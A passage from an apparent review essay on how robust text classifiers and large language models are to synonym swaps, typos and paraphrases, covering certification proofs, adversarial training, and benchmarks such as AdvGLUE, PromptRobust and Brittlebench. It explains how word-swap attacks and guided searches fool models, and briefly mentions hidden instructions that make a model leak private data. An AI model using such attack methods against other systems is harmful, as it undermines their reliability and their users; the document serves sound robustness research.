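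| Network and dataset | Growth bound matrix, clean | Growth bound matrix, attacked | S-GBT, clean | S-GBT, attacked, as reported | S-GBT, attacked, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 90.2 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 92.3 | about 73 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 89.6 | 84.3 | 88.4 | 92.4 | about 82 |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! | 72.8 | 67.3 | 63.3 | 90.7 | about 57 |
| LSTM, Yahoo! | 73.0 | 68.6 | 66.4 | 89.8 | about 60 |

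On this reading, the 2026 method does worse than the 2025 one in all four cases. It makes a correct answer harder to overturn but gives fewer correct answers to begin with.

The method also has technical limits. In convolutional networks that use the most common activation function, the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. This leaves nothing to penalise, so *S-GBT* had to use a smoother function. For LSTMs, it computes T only for the last step in each reading direction. A word at the start of a review reaches that step through all the steps before it, and a real guarantee would have to account for their effects.

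### Guarantees for large language models

Smoothing requires only a network's answers, whereas boxes and growth bounds require access to its weights and a design simple enough to analyse. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses smoothing for this reason and describes other certification methods as difficult to scale to large models.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, applied smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5, which they could query only from outside. Their method works as follows:

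1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance and removes the less important ones, leaving a text of fixed length.
2. The program makes 1,000 copies, each with a random selection of the words replaced by synonyms, mainly from WordNet.
3. It turns each copy into a vector, groups the copies by similarity and keeps only the largest group.
4. The model classifies these copies, and the most common answer wins.
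5. A formula like RanMASK's gives the number of words that an attacker could change without affecting the result.

The guarantee covered an average of 1.58 words for short film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Masking alone gave 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. An earlier method that uses a language model to fill in the masked words gave 1.38, 3.08 and 0.92, and took almost seven times as long.

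The proof does not fully support even these small numbers. It covers changes to the shortened text, but an attacker changes the original, and a changed word can affect which words are kept when the text is shortened. The proof also assumes that the words filled in at the hidden positions depend only on which positions are hidden. In the method's example, each hidden word is replaced with a synonym. If the attacker has changed the hidden word, its synonyms change too, so copies that the proof treats as identical are different.

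Another problem with the mathematics result is that its formula covers any replacement, not only synonyms. Replacing "more" with "fewer" in a word problem often changes the correct answer, so a model that kept its answer under every single-word replacement would get many of the altered problems wrong. This robustness is desirable only if the attacker's words are limited to ones that preserve the answer, and a masking proof cannot express that limit.

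A sound guarantee for a large model is possible in principle. SAFER's theorem doesn't depend on the model's size, so someone could apply it to a current model by paying for the queries. The guarantee would cover a system that classifies hundreds or thousands of randomly altered copies of each text and counts the answers. This is reasonable for a spam filter but expensive for a chatbot. A program must also be able to count the answers, as it can with labels or numbers. People mostly want free-form replies from these models, and someone would first have to define when two of those are the same.

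## Whether robustness to substitutions carries over to other changes

The claim that word substitutions are a stepping stone to other changes can be about methods or about models. Jia and colleagues hoped to extend their methods to other changes, while Dong and colleagues' version implies that models that withstand word swaps also do better on typing errors, insertions and paraphrases. The evidence favours the claim about methods. Support for the claim about models is patchy and comes mostly from tests with other word swaps.

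### One proof method for synonyms and typing errors

In 2019, Huang and colleagues used interval bound propagation to verify models against both synonym swaps and typing errors. They allowed the attacker at most δ substitutions per sentence. Their method starts with the versions of the sentence that contain a single substitution. If x stands for the vectors of the original sentence and p_m for those of the m-th such version, the method computes

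z_m = x + δ(p_m − x)

for each m. These points lie δ times as far from the original as the versions themselves. Together with x, they form the corners of a shape that contains every sentence with up to δ substitutions. For example, with δ = 3, a sentence with three substitutions is exactly the average of three corners. The program runs each corner through the network's first layer, records the lowest and highest value of every output, and continues with ordinary intervals from there.

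This calculation works the same way for words and characters. In the synonym tests, the replacements came from PPDB, a database of paraphrases. In the typing tests, each character could change to one neighbouring key on an American keyboard. With three substitutions, a short film review had at most 5,136 versions in the synonym tests and about 1.4 million in the typing tests. Huang and colleagues could therefore run every version through the model and compute robust accuracy exactly.

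| Training | Synonyms: unaltered | Synonyms: under HotFlip | Synonyms: robust accuracy | Typos: unaltered | Typos: under HotFlip | Typos: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Randomly altered copies | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial training | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Interval training | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

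Interval training improved robust accuracy over adversarial training by 47 points for typing errors, but by only two points for synonyms. Adversarial training had 74.9% accuracy on typing errors under the HotFlip attack, but the exhaustive check found many failures that HotFlip had missed. In one review, replacing "seen" with "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" changed the answer.

The method therefore carried over well, at least for the shallow convolutional networks that Huang and colleagues used. But they trained separate word-level and character-level networks, so their results don't show whether a model that withstands synonym substitutions also withstands typing errors.

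### Insertions, deletions and reordering

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, wanted to cover a wider range of changes, including insertions and deletions, and designed a small language for describing them. Each transformation T consists of a pattern, which picks out the parts of a text that may change, and a function that lists the possible replacements. A specification

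S = {(T_1, δ_1), …, (T_n, δ_n)}

allows up to δ_i uses of each transformation T_i, as long as no two changes overlap. Suppose one transformation replaces "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", and another swaps two adjacent vowels. With one use of each, "This house is nice" has six versions, including the original and "This huose is pleasant". Another transformation might delete common function words, turning "They are at school" into "They at school". A program can generate all the allowed texts, so the rules remain as exact as a word list.

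Their training method, A3T, combines search with intervals. Search can handle any transformation but may miss the worst case, and intervals, which cover every case, are often too wide. For each training text, A3T might search for the most damaging deletions, compute intervals that cover all the synonym swaps in each shortened text, and train on the worst result. Zhang and colleagues report that the resulting models withstood combinations of changes better than models trained with earlier methods.

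A3T does not prove that a model is robust, because its search may miss a worse deletion. Zhang and colleagues measured robust accuracy by checking every allowed text, which is practical only when a specification allows few changes. Goyal and colleagues describe a later method, ARC, that provides proofs for recurrent networks against sets of texts defined in this way. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Welbl and colleagues, who used interval bounds to verify attention-based models against word deletion. Jia and colleagues had hoped for this kind of extension.

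*Text-CRS* covers word substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. It relies on voting, so it also works with BERT. The method represents a text's word vectors and word order separately. A synonym swap changes only the vectors, reordering changes only the order, and insertions and deletions change both. The method uses a different kind of random noise for each operation. For example, it shuffles words to protect against reordering and blanks them out to protect against deletion.

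The guarantee for reordering is the simplest. If the winning answer has at least a share a of the votes and the runner-up at most b, the answer is safe as long as the words move by a total of less than

λ(a − b) places,

where λ sets how widely the method shuffles the words. With λ = 50, a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, the limit is 45 places. Swapping two neighbouring words moves each by one place, so the guarantee covers 22 such swaps.

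With BERT and low noise, *Text-CRS* certified 89.6% of IMDB reviews against substitution, 92.2% against reordering, 90.8% against insertion and 91.4% against deletion. Ordinary BERT classified 91.5% of unaltered reviews correctly. These certified accuracies look high, but they omit the size of change each guarantee covers, and they fall as the required size increases.

For insertions and deletions, the method also shuffles the whole text, so the vote cannot use the original word order. This does little harm in the paper's tasks, which are sorting news by topic and rating reviews. It would do much more harm in natural language inference, where "a dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog" can need different answers.

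*Text-CRS* trains a separate model for each operation. Its insertion guarantee can in principle cover all four operations, because each one changes the vectors, their order or both. Even so, each type of change required a suitable kind of noise and a new theorem. The general approach carries over from substitutions to other changes, but a guarantee against substitutions does not cover those changes.

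### From one word-swap attack to another

A model trained against one word-swap attack should at least do better against others. Yoo and Qi (2021) tested this in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* with their fast attack, A2T. They trained BERT on ordinary texts for one round, then for three more with altered texts added. Before each of those three rounds, A2T used counter-fitted vectors and strict filters to produce new altered texts, equal in number to a fifth of the training set. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, before and after this training.

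| Attack | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| Garg and Ramakrishnan | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| Sememe attack | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

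On IMDB, the training helped against every attack, including PWWS and the sememe attack, which draw their substitutes from other sources, so the model had learned more than A2T's own word list. On the other datasets, most of the improvements were small. A2T's success rate on SNLI fell by 38 points, but PWWS still succeeded on 97.5% of pairs. Some of those "errors" are presumably correct answers, because the substitution changed the pair's right label, and good training should not remove them.

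Training against one kind of word swap can also make a model more vulnerable to another. When Yoo and Qi trained BERT on replacements predicted by a masked language model, TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose from 55.9% to 67.7%.

Yoo and Qi also tested the A2T-trained model on adversarial texts that had fooled the ordinary BERT model. On IMDB, it correctly classified 94% of the texts TextFooler had produced. But when they ran TextFooler against the trained model itself, the attack succeeded 66% of the time, so testing a defence on reused texts can make it look much more robust than it is.

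A2T training also had some benefit on unaltered texts from other sources. The IMDB model's accuracy on Yelp reviews rose from 92.1% to 92.5%, and the SNLI model's accuracy on MultiNLI, a more varied collection of sentence pairs, rose from 73.3% to 73.8%. However, the accuracy of the model trained on short film reviews fell from 90.6% to 88.5% on Yelp. These differences are small, and they concern ordinary accuracy on a new kind of text, not robustness to a new kind of change.

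### Between words and characters

A better test of the claim about models is to train one against word swaps and then attack it with typing errors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this in their paper on the Charmer attack. They trained BERT on short film reviews, with five runs against one-character edits from Charmer and five against TextGrad, a word-level attack that uses the model's gradients. The table gives averages in percent, with the spread across each set of five runs.

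| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of one-character edits | Success of TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4 | 64.0 | 95.2 |
| Against character edits | 87.2 ± 1.3 | 20.3 ± 1.2 | 95.2 ± 1.2 |
| Against word-level changes | 80.9 ± 0.6 | 67.3 ± 4.9 | 71.4 ± 3.6 |

Each kind of training helped only against its own kind of change. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that word-level training makes a model less robust to character edits, because the success rate of character-level attacks rose by 3.3 points. That rise is smaller than the spread between runs, so it could easily be chance. The result is still evidence against the claim that robustness to word substitutions carries over to other changes, because if it did, the success rate should have clearly fallen.

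Word-level training looks worse when measured by accuracy under attack. Under one-character edits, the ordinary model gets about 33% of reviews right (92.4% × 0.36), and the model with word-level training gets about 26%, mostly because the training lowered its clean accuracy.

TextGrad may be a poor stand-in for synonym swaps, though, because more than half of its outputs change the meaning. A model trained on them learns many wrong labels, which may explain why its clean accuracy fell by more than 11 points. Training on better synonyms would probably do less damage, but it is not obvious why it would help with typing errors. Synonym training teaches a model that "awful" and "dreadful" have similar meanings, but BERT may split a misspelling such as "awfvl" into pieces that never appear in the training texts.

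In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested the opposite direction. They asked whether unrealistic attacks that take little compute are good enough for training, and counted character edits as unrealistic because a proofreading program can undo most of them. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, against DeepWordBug, which misspells important words, and compared it with a model trained against TextFooler. The figures are accuracies under attack, in percent.

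| Texts and attack | Ordinary training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Short film reviews, PWWS | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News articles, TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| News articles, PWWS | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |

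Training on misspellings helped in every case, but much less than training on word swaps. It gave between a third and just over half as much improvement against PWWS, and less than a third as much against TextFooler. Generating four times as many misspelled texts still gave less improvement than training on word swaps.

To find out why, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the model's vectors for the altered texts. Misspellings and word swaps moved a text in similar directions, which may be why training on one helped against the other. But the misspelled texts stayed close together, while TextFooler's were more spread out, so training on misspellings left much of the vulnerable region uncovered.

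Abad Rocamora and colleagues found no such benefit from training on character edits, but they allowed only one edit per text, whereas DeepWordBug can misspell several words. A model trained on texts with several important words misspelled may learn to rely on the rest of the text, which would also help against word substitutions, though neither paper tests this explanation.

### Reordered and reworded texts

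One test in *Text-CRS* looks more favourable to the claim about models. It tested models with SAFER, the voting defence designed only for synonym swaps, on texts that had fooled undefended models. On average, the defended models correctly classified 80% of the reordered texts, 72% to 76% of the texts with inserted words, depending on the attack, and 67% of the texts with deleted words.

However, these are old adversarial texts, and the results of Yoo and Qi show that such texts can be misleading. A new attack aimed at SAFER would probably succeed more often. The test also lacks a comparison with a second undefended model, which might classify many of the same texts correctly just because it makes different errors from the first. The results for CISS, the other substitution defence in the test, varied widely. On IMDB, it correctly classified only 25% to 33% of the reordered, lengthened or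 shortened reviews.

Some of these texts may also have lost their original meaning. *Text-CRS* used a version of ChatGPT to compare them with the originals, and the model rated only 53% to 63% of the reordered texts as having the same meaning, depending on the dataset.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MPAT*, tested transfer in the reverse direction, from training on paraphrases to withstanding word swaps. They trained some models only on paraphrases and others only on synonym swaps, then attacked both with word swaps, apparently using PWWS. On IMDB, a recurrent network's accuracy under attack was 21.6% with ordinary training, 44.5% with paraphrases and 80.3% with synonyms. For BERT, it was 59.4%, 60.4% and 72.1%. The training synonyms came from WordNet, which PWWS also uses, so this comparison favours synonym training.

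The result was different on SNLI, where a network designed for natural language inference had an accuracy under attack of 69.4% with ordinary training, 83.5% with paraphrases and 79.3% with synonyms. Yoo and Qi also found some benefit from rewording. When they expanded the training data with texts that had been translated into German and back, A2T's success rate against BERT fell from 42.9% to 33.1% on IMDB and from 53.3% to 48.3% on SNLI.

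Paraphrases often replace words as well as change sentence structure, so it makes sense that training on them helps somewhat with word swaps. Synonym training gives a model no practice with new sentence structures, so it may help less with paraphrases. None of these studies tests whether it does, although robustness to word swaps would have to carry over to paraphrases to be a step towards broader robustness. A convincing test would train a model on good synonyms, attack it with newly generated typing errors and paraphrases, and compare it with an ordinary model of similar clean accuracy.

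### Random swaps and deliberate attacks

Most people who reword a text are not trying to fool a model, so robustness to attacks would matter more if it also predicted how a model handles ordinary variation. Yang and colleagues compared robustness to adversarial and ordinary word swaps, using the same kind of replacements for both. For each word, they kept up to five HowNet synonyms with similar word vectors, and they allowed changes to at most a quarter of the words.

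An attack that keeps several promising versions of a text and looks ahead for the best word to change next fooled BERT on nearly 90% of IMDB reviews. Random versions seldom fooled BERT, even with 5,000 drawn for each review in a test sample. Most random versions change close to the maximum number of words, so dozens of random swaps usually failed to fool BERT, even though four or five well-chosen ones could.

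Both results can be true. Suppose that 1% of the allowed versions of a review cause the model to make an error. One version picked at random then has a 1% chance of causing an error, but someone who tries 500 random versions has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that does, since 1 − 0.99^500 = 0.993. A guided search needs fewer tries and can find errors much rarer than 1%.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's errors on these adversarial texts are ordinary mistakes. If writers choose between synonyms more or less at random, somebody might have written any of the altered texts, and the model gets a small share of them wrong, as it does with other texts. On this view, the attack finds rare errors very efficiently but doesn't show that they are common.

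However, errors are not always rare. For 200 randomly chosen texts from each dataset, Yang and colleagues checked every version with a small number of swaps. BERT classified every one-swap version correctly for 87.3% of the IMDB reviews, and every version with up to three swaps correctly for 61.5%. For SNLI, the figures were only 28.6% and 7.6%. An eight-word hypothesis with five substitutes per word has 40 one-swap versions, so a single misclassified version means an error rate of one in 40. Some of the swaps that caused errors will have changed the correct label, but an ordinary writer could easily make the others by accident.

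The word list matters for random swaps too. When Ren and colleagues replaced words with random WordNet synonyms, one network's accuracy on IMDB nearly halved, a far larger effect than Yang and colleagues' results would suggest. The two teams used different networks as well as different lists, but WordNet includes synonyms for other senses of a word, and swapping in many of these would make any review harder to classify.

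Training for random changes and training for the worst case also give different results. In Huang and colleagues' tests with typing errors, training on randomly altered copies hardly raised robust accuracy, while interval training raised it about sevenfold but lowered clean accuracy by more than five points. That loss may be acceptable for a spam filter, whose opponents can keep trying until a message gets through. For a program that summarises opinions in film reviews, accuracy on random rewordings is probably the more useful measure, though random synonym swaps cover only a small part of the variation in how people write.

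## Whether word substitutions still test large language models

Most of the results so far come from small classifiers trained for a single task. A large language model instead receives an instruction, such as "decide whether this review is positive or negative", followed by the text, so a tester can alter either part. Swapping words in the instruction can affect every answer the model gives under it, not just the answer for one review.

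Large models may cope better with synonyms than small classifiers do. Hauser and colleagues found that the attacks tend to insert rare words, and a model trained on a large part of the web has seen most of these words far more often.

### AdvGLUE

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a fixed set of altered texts that lets researchers compare models without running a new attack on each one. The texts are based on five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests: one on sentiment, one on duplicate questions and three on inference. The test set has 4,978 examples, including word swaps, typos, restructured sentences, added distractions and adversarial examples written by people.

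Each text altered by word swaps, typos or restructured sentences had to fool BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Word-level attacks could change at most 15% of the words. At least four of five annotators then had to give the altered text the same label as the original. Only about 10% of the altered texts passed these filters.

Wang and colleagues say that the other 90% changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but their own breakdown shows that automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts before anyone read them. The annotators rejected 50% to 70% of the rest. That rate is lower than 90%, but it is still a poor result for the attacks, and it agrees with the studies of readers described earlier.

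The table gives accuracies in percent for three models trained on ordinary GLUE data. DeBERTa had the highest average on AdvGLUE.

| Change | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps from TextFooler | 42.0 | 56.5 | 65.1 |
| Word swaps from BERT-Attack | 45.2 | 60.5 | 68.0 |
| Word swaps from the sememe attack | 45.9 | 49.8 | 65.3 |
| Typos | 32.0 | 57.2 | 74.9 |
| Restructured sentences | 44.9 | 50.5 | 57.4 |
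| Added distractions | 24.2 | 41.9 | 47.2 |
| Inference examples written by people to fool models | 13.5 | 16.6 | 22.8 |

All these figures are far below the models' averages on unaltered GLUE, which range from 86% to 93%. But even in 2021, all three models did worse on the distractions than on the word swaps. This was despite the test set including only word swaps that had already fooled similar models, a filter not applied to the distractions.

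### PromptRobust

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacked the instructions without changing the texts. The benchmark is also known as PromptBench, a name it now shares with a broader software library. For each instruction, an attack program searched for a version that made the model fail on as many examples as possible. The benchmark contains 4,788 altered instructions and covers 13 datasets, from film reviews to translation and mathematics.

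Changing the instruction does not change the correct answers, because those are set by the examples. The altered instruction only has to leave the task recognisable, not preserve its exact meaning. In one case, TextFooler changed "calculate the answer to the following problem" to "calculate the address to the following problem". A reader can still guess what to do, mostly because a mathematics problem follows. Five volunteers accepted at least 85% of the altered instructions they judged. They rejected one that changed "choose between 'positive' and 'negative'" to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'".

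To compare tasks with different kinds of score, Zhu and colleagues report the relative drop:

drop = 1 − (score with the altered instruction) / (score with the original)

A fall from 80% to 60% is therefore a drop of 25%. The table gives averages over all models and datasets.

| Attack | What it changes | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | words | 33% |
| TextFooler | words | 31% |
| Translation from six other languages | the whole instruction | 22% |
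| TextBugger | mostly characters | 21% |
| DeepWordBug | characters | 17% |
| CheckList | adds random strings | 12% |
| StressTest | adds irrelevant statements | 11% |

Word swaps lowered performance the most, but the averages combine very different models. Performance fell by 69% for Vicuna and 51% for Llama 2, two open chat models with 13 billion parameters each. It fell by 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for both GPT-4 and UL2, an open model from Google. Even with unaltered instructions, Vicuna classified only 21% of film-review sentences correctly on a task where guessing would get half right, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. A large relative drop from such a low start reflects poor instruction following and has little to do with synonyms.

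The figure for GPT-4 is also hard to interpret. Producing one altered instruction took about 100 passes through a dataset, so Zhu and colleagues considered a direct attack on GPT-4 too expensive and tested it with the instructions that had fooled ChatGPT. Such instructions transfer poorly between models. Those that BERT-Attack made against ChatGPT lowered the score of Flan-T5, a much smaller model, by only 5% on average. The GPT-4 figure may therefore reflect either robustness or the use of instructions made for another model.

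Adding three solved examples to the instruction reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%, which makes sense because the examples show the task even if the instruction is garbled.

### Texts made to fool BERT

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DA³*, altered texts to fool BERT and then tested them on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had no training on the tasks. On sentences from film reviews, TextFooler's changes fooled BERT 95% of the time, but the same texts fooled Llama 2 only 24% of the time. DeepWordBug's misspellings transferred even less well, fooling BERT 82% of the time and Llama 2 only 9%.

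The result was quite different for the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where TextFooler's texts caused Llama 2 to err 58% of the time. But a clumsy word swap can make a correct sentence ungrammatical, so many of the answers counted as errors may be right.

The experiment with Llama 2 shows that most of the swaps that fooled BERT did so because of something particular to BERT, since a swap that had really reversed a sentence's sentiment should have changed both models' answers. The drop from 95% to 24% does not show that Llama 2 is four times as robust as BERT, because the attack never searched for Llama 2's weaknesses. Yoo and Qi's trained BERT model also did far better on reused texts than against a new attack.

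### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial and six open models on reworded exam questions. The October 2026 version covers six multiple-choice benchmarks in subjects such as science, logic and mathematics. GPT-4o rewrote each question in three ways: by changing the words, by changing the sentence structure, and freely. The first, which the paper calls lexical paraphrasing, is its closest test to word substitution, although GPT-4o need not replace words one for one. The rewriting was good, with about 98% of three human raters' scores in the top two grades of a five-point scale.

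The table shows average accuracy in percent, without solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Unaltered | New words | New structure | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 81.5 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 66.4 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 43.5 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 34.2 |

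Substituting words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than a tenth of a point, and the smallest Llama model improved. GPT-5 was the exception. It lost 4.8 points, but it was unstable in general at this setting. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.7 points, and telling it to adopt a persona lowered it by 4.0, so its loss on reworded questions may have little to do with vocabulary.

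The typos did more damage, but the comparison is uneven because the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, far higher than in ordinary writing. The paraphrases may also have made some questions easier. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o standardises the language of a question, or that models do better on text written by other models.

An unchanged average can also hide a lot of movement, since a model may lose some questions and gain others. *Brittlebench* measures this by recording the share p_i of versions of question i that the model gets right. The total variance in correctness then splits into two parts:

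total variance = variance of the p_i + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

The variance of the p_i comes from some questions being harder than others. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) comes from answers that change with the wording, and its share of the sum of the two is the model's brittleness score. Suppose a model gets one question right in every version and another in half of them. The p_i are 1 and 0.5, their variance is 0.0625, and the average of p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.125, so the brittleness score is 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds.

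This score was above 25% for the commercial models and around half for most open ones. It covers every kind of change in the benchmark, including typos and stray quotation marks, so it does not measure how often a synonym alone flips an answer. The score also tends to look bad for a model that is nearly always right, because little else makes that model's results vary.

Both companies have released stronger models since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so these figures don't describe the leading models of late 2026.

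Other recent tests put synonyms into instructions. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) divides a prompt into parts, such as the role, the directive and the examples, and replaces 10% of the words in one part with WordNet synonyms. For example, "a sentiment classification agent" becomes "a sentiment analysis agent". This can show which part of a prompt is most sensitive to wording. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) puts synonyms into descriptions of programming tasks. Running the generated code then shows whether it is still correct. The paper points out that earlier studies of code generation all used overall measures such as the attack success rate.

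*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) has perhaps the most useful design. It tests six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on programming tasks with two kinds of word change. One replaces an ordinary term with an obscure technical synonym, so the model should write equivalent code. The other replaces a word with its opposite, such as "max" with "min", so the code should change. A model that has memorised a well-known problem and ignores the details of its description would pass the synonym test but fail the reversal test. Classic benchmarks cannot detect this because they only reward a model for keeping its answer.

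### Whether strong models have outgrown the test

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 support the view that strong models mostly handle synonyms correctly. People who hold this view expect the remaining failures in long rewordings, in the instructions themselves and in deliberate manipulation. Some of the evidence also suggests that synonyms are a poor place to look for weaknesses. In *Brittlebench*, putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered the smallest Llama model's score by 21.6 points and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's by 16.5, far more than any paraphrase did.

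The evidence on rewording is weaker. On exam questions, changing the sentence structure hardly hurt more than changing the words, and free rewriting was about as harmless. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) calls paraphrasing the more challenging change because it can alter both vocabulary and syntax. But that study rewords whole articles from which the model generates text, and these are much longer than exam questions. Long rewordings may well be harder, but the exam results can't show whether they are.

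Deliberate manipulation, such as hiding an instruction in a document to make a model leak private data, is a separate problem. A model could withstand every synonym substitution and still obey the hidden instruction. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their benchmark, which imitates the mistakes and word choices of ordinary users.

The biggest weakness in the case against word swaps is that the reassuring results are averages over rewordings that were not chosen to be difficult. BERT might also have looked robust by that standard, since it withstood most random swaps in tests by Yang and colleagues but not a guided search. To show that word swaps no longer challenge a current model, researchers would need to run a search directed at that model, use good synonyms, and have people check the texts that fool it. Such a search is expensive, and many commercial models don't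 provide confidence scores to guide it, though the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues needs only the model's answers. Proofs of robustness can't yet replace the search, because the guarantees for large models cover changes to only one or a few words at a time.

Defenders of word swaps also argue, more modestly, that a swap isolates sensitivity to wording better than other changes do, because it leaves a text's length, order and layout almost untouched. Typos and broken words introduce other problems. On a test of code writing, such changes cut the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 37.2% to 0.9%. Romanou and colleagues found that the models were copying broken words from the prompt into their programs, which then failed to run even when the logic was right. A synonym in the task description wouldn't cause this failure, as long as it didn't change any variable names.

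Word substitutions can also help separate a model's sensitivity to wording from its sensitivity to meaning. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) replaces a chosen share of the words in a text with WordNet synonyms and, in a separate test, with random words. If the model reacts nearly as strongly to the synonyms as to the random words, it is probably responding more to the change of word than to any change of meaning. The study uses only small models (GPT-2 and two versions of Qwen2.5, with at most 1.5 billion parameters), but the same comparison would work on larger ones.

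Random synonym swaps already separate strong models poorly in the *Brittlebench* figures, and I expect them to become even less effective. They are still useful as a control, because a model that fails on them has a basic problem that can be found without a harder test.

### Synonym swaps in tests of detectors and watermarks

Researchers also use synonym swaps to test systems that identify machine-written text. Bad synonyms matter less here because the correct answer depends on who or what wrote the original text. Replacing "recommend" with "urge" spoils the sentence but doesn't change that answer. The main objection to word swaps in sentiment analysis and inference, that they can change the correct answer, therefore mostly doesn't apply.

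*IndicDetect* (Devalla, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors of machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, using examples from GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-v3.2. Synonym swaps are one of its seven types of edit, which also include paraphrases, misspellings and extra spaces. Detectors that need no training did considerably worse on edited texts and on texts from unfamiliar models, and the edits hurt detection most in Hindi. The quality of the synonyms is uncertain because the paper describes them both as pairs annotated by people and as lists generated by a language model.

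*Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (Chang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for telling whether a model edited a person's text or wrote a new one. The system assigns each role a random half of the model's vocabulary and makes the words in the relevant half slightly more likely as the model writes. A program later counts the words from each half. By chance, about 100 words of a 200-word text should come from a given half. Fewer than one text in 10,000 would have 130 or more by chance, so a count that high is strong evidence of the role.

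To test the system, Chang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with WordNet synonyms. They chose this edit because they considered it "one of the simplest and most controllable forms" of editing after generation, and because it leaves the sentence structure unchanged. Even with every eligible word replaced, accuracy at telling human, edited and newly written texts apart fell by less than about 6 points for GPT-2 and 14 for a small Llama 3 model. Accuracy fell more sharply when another language model paraphrased the sentences, especially once it had rewritten most of them. The synonym test suggests that the mark survives word swaps because much of it lies in the function words and other parts of the text that the swaps leave in place.

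Word swaps can also reveal how a watermark works. *SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026) puts the mark in the grammar of a text by nudging the model towards certain constructions, such as the passive voice or a particular clause order. Its detector still found the mark in 100% of texts after synonym swaps, on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Detection of SAEMark, an earlier watermark that relies on features related to meaning, fell to between 2% and 27% under word-level edits. A test limited to synonym swaps would have missed SLAM's weakness to paraphrases that restructure sentences, which can remove the mark but also lower the quality of the text. Three watermarks that favour certain words remained detectable in 50% to 64% of texts after paraphrasing.
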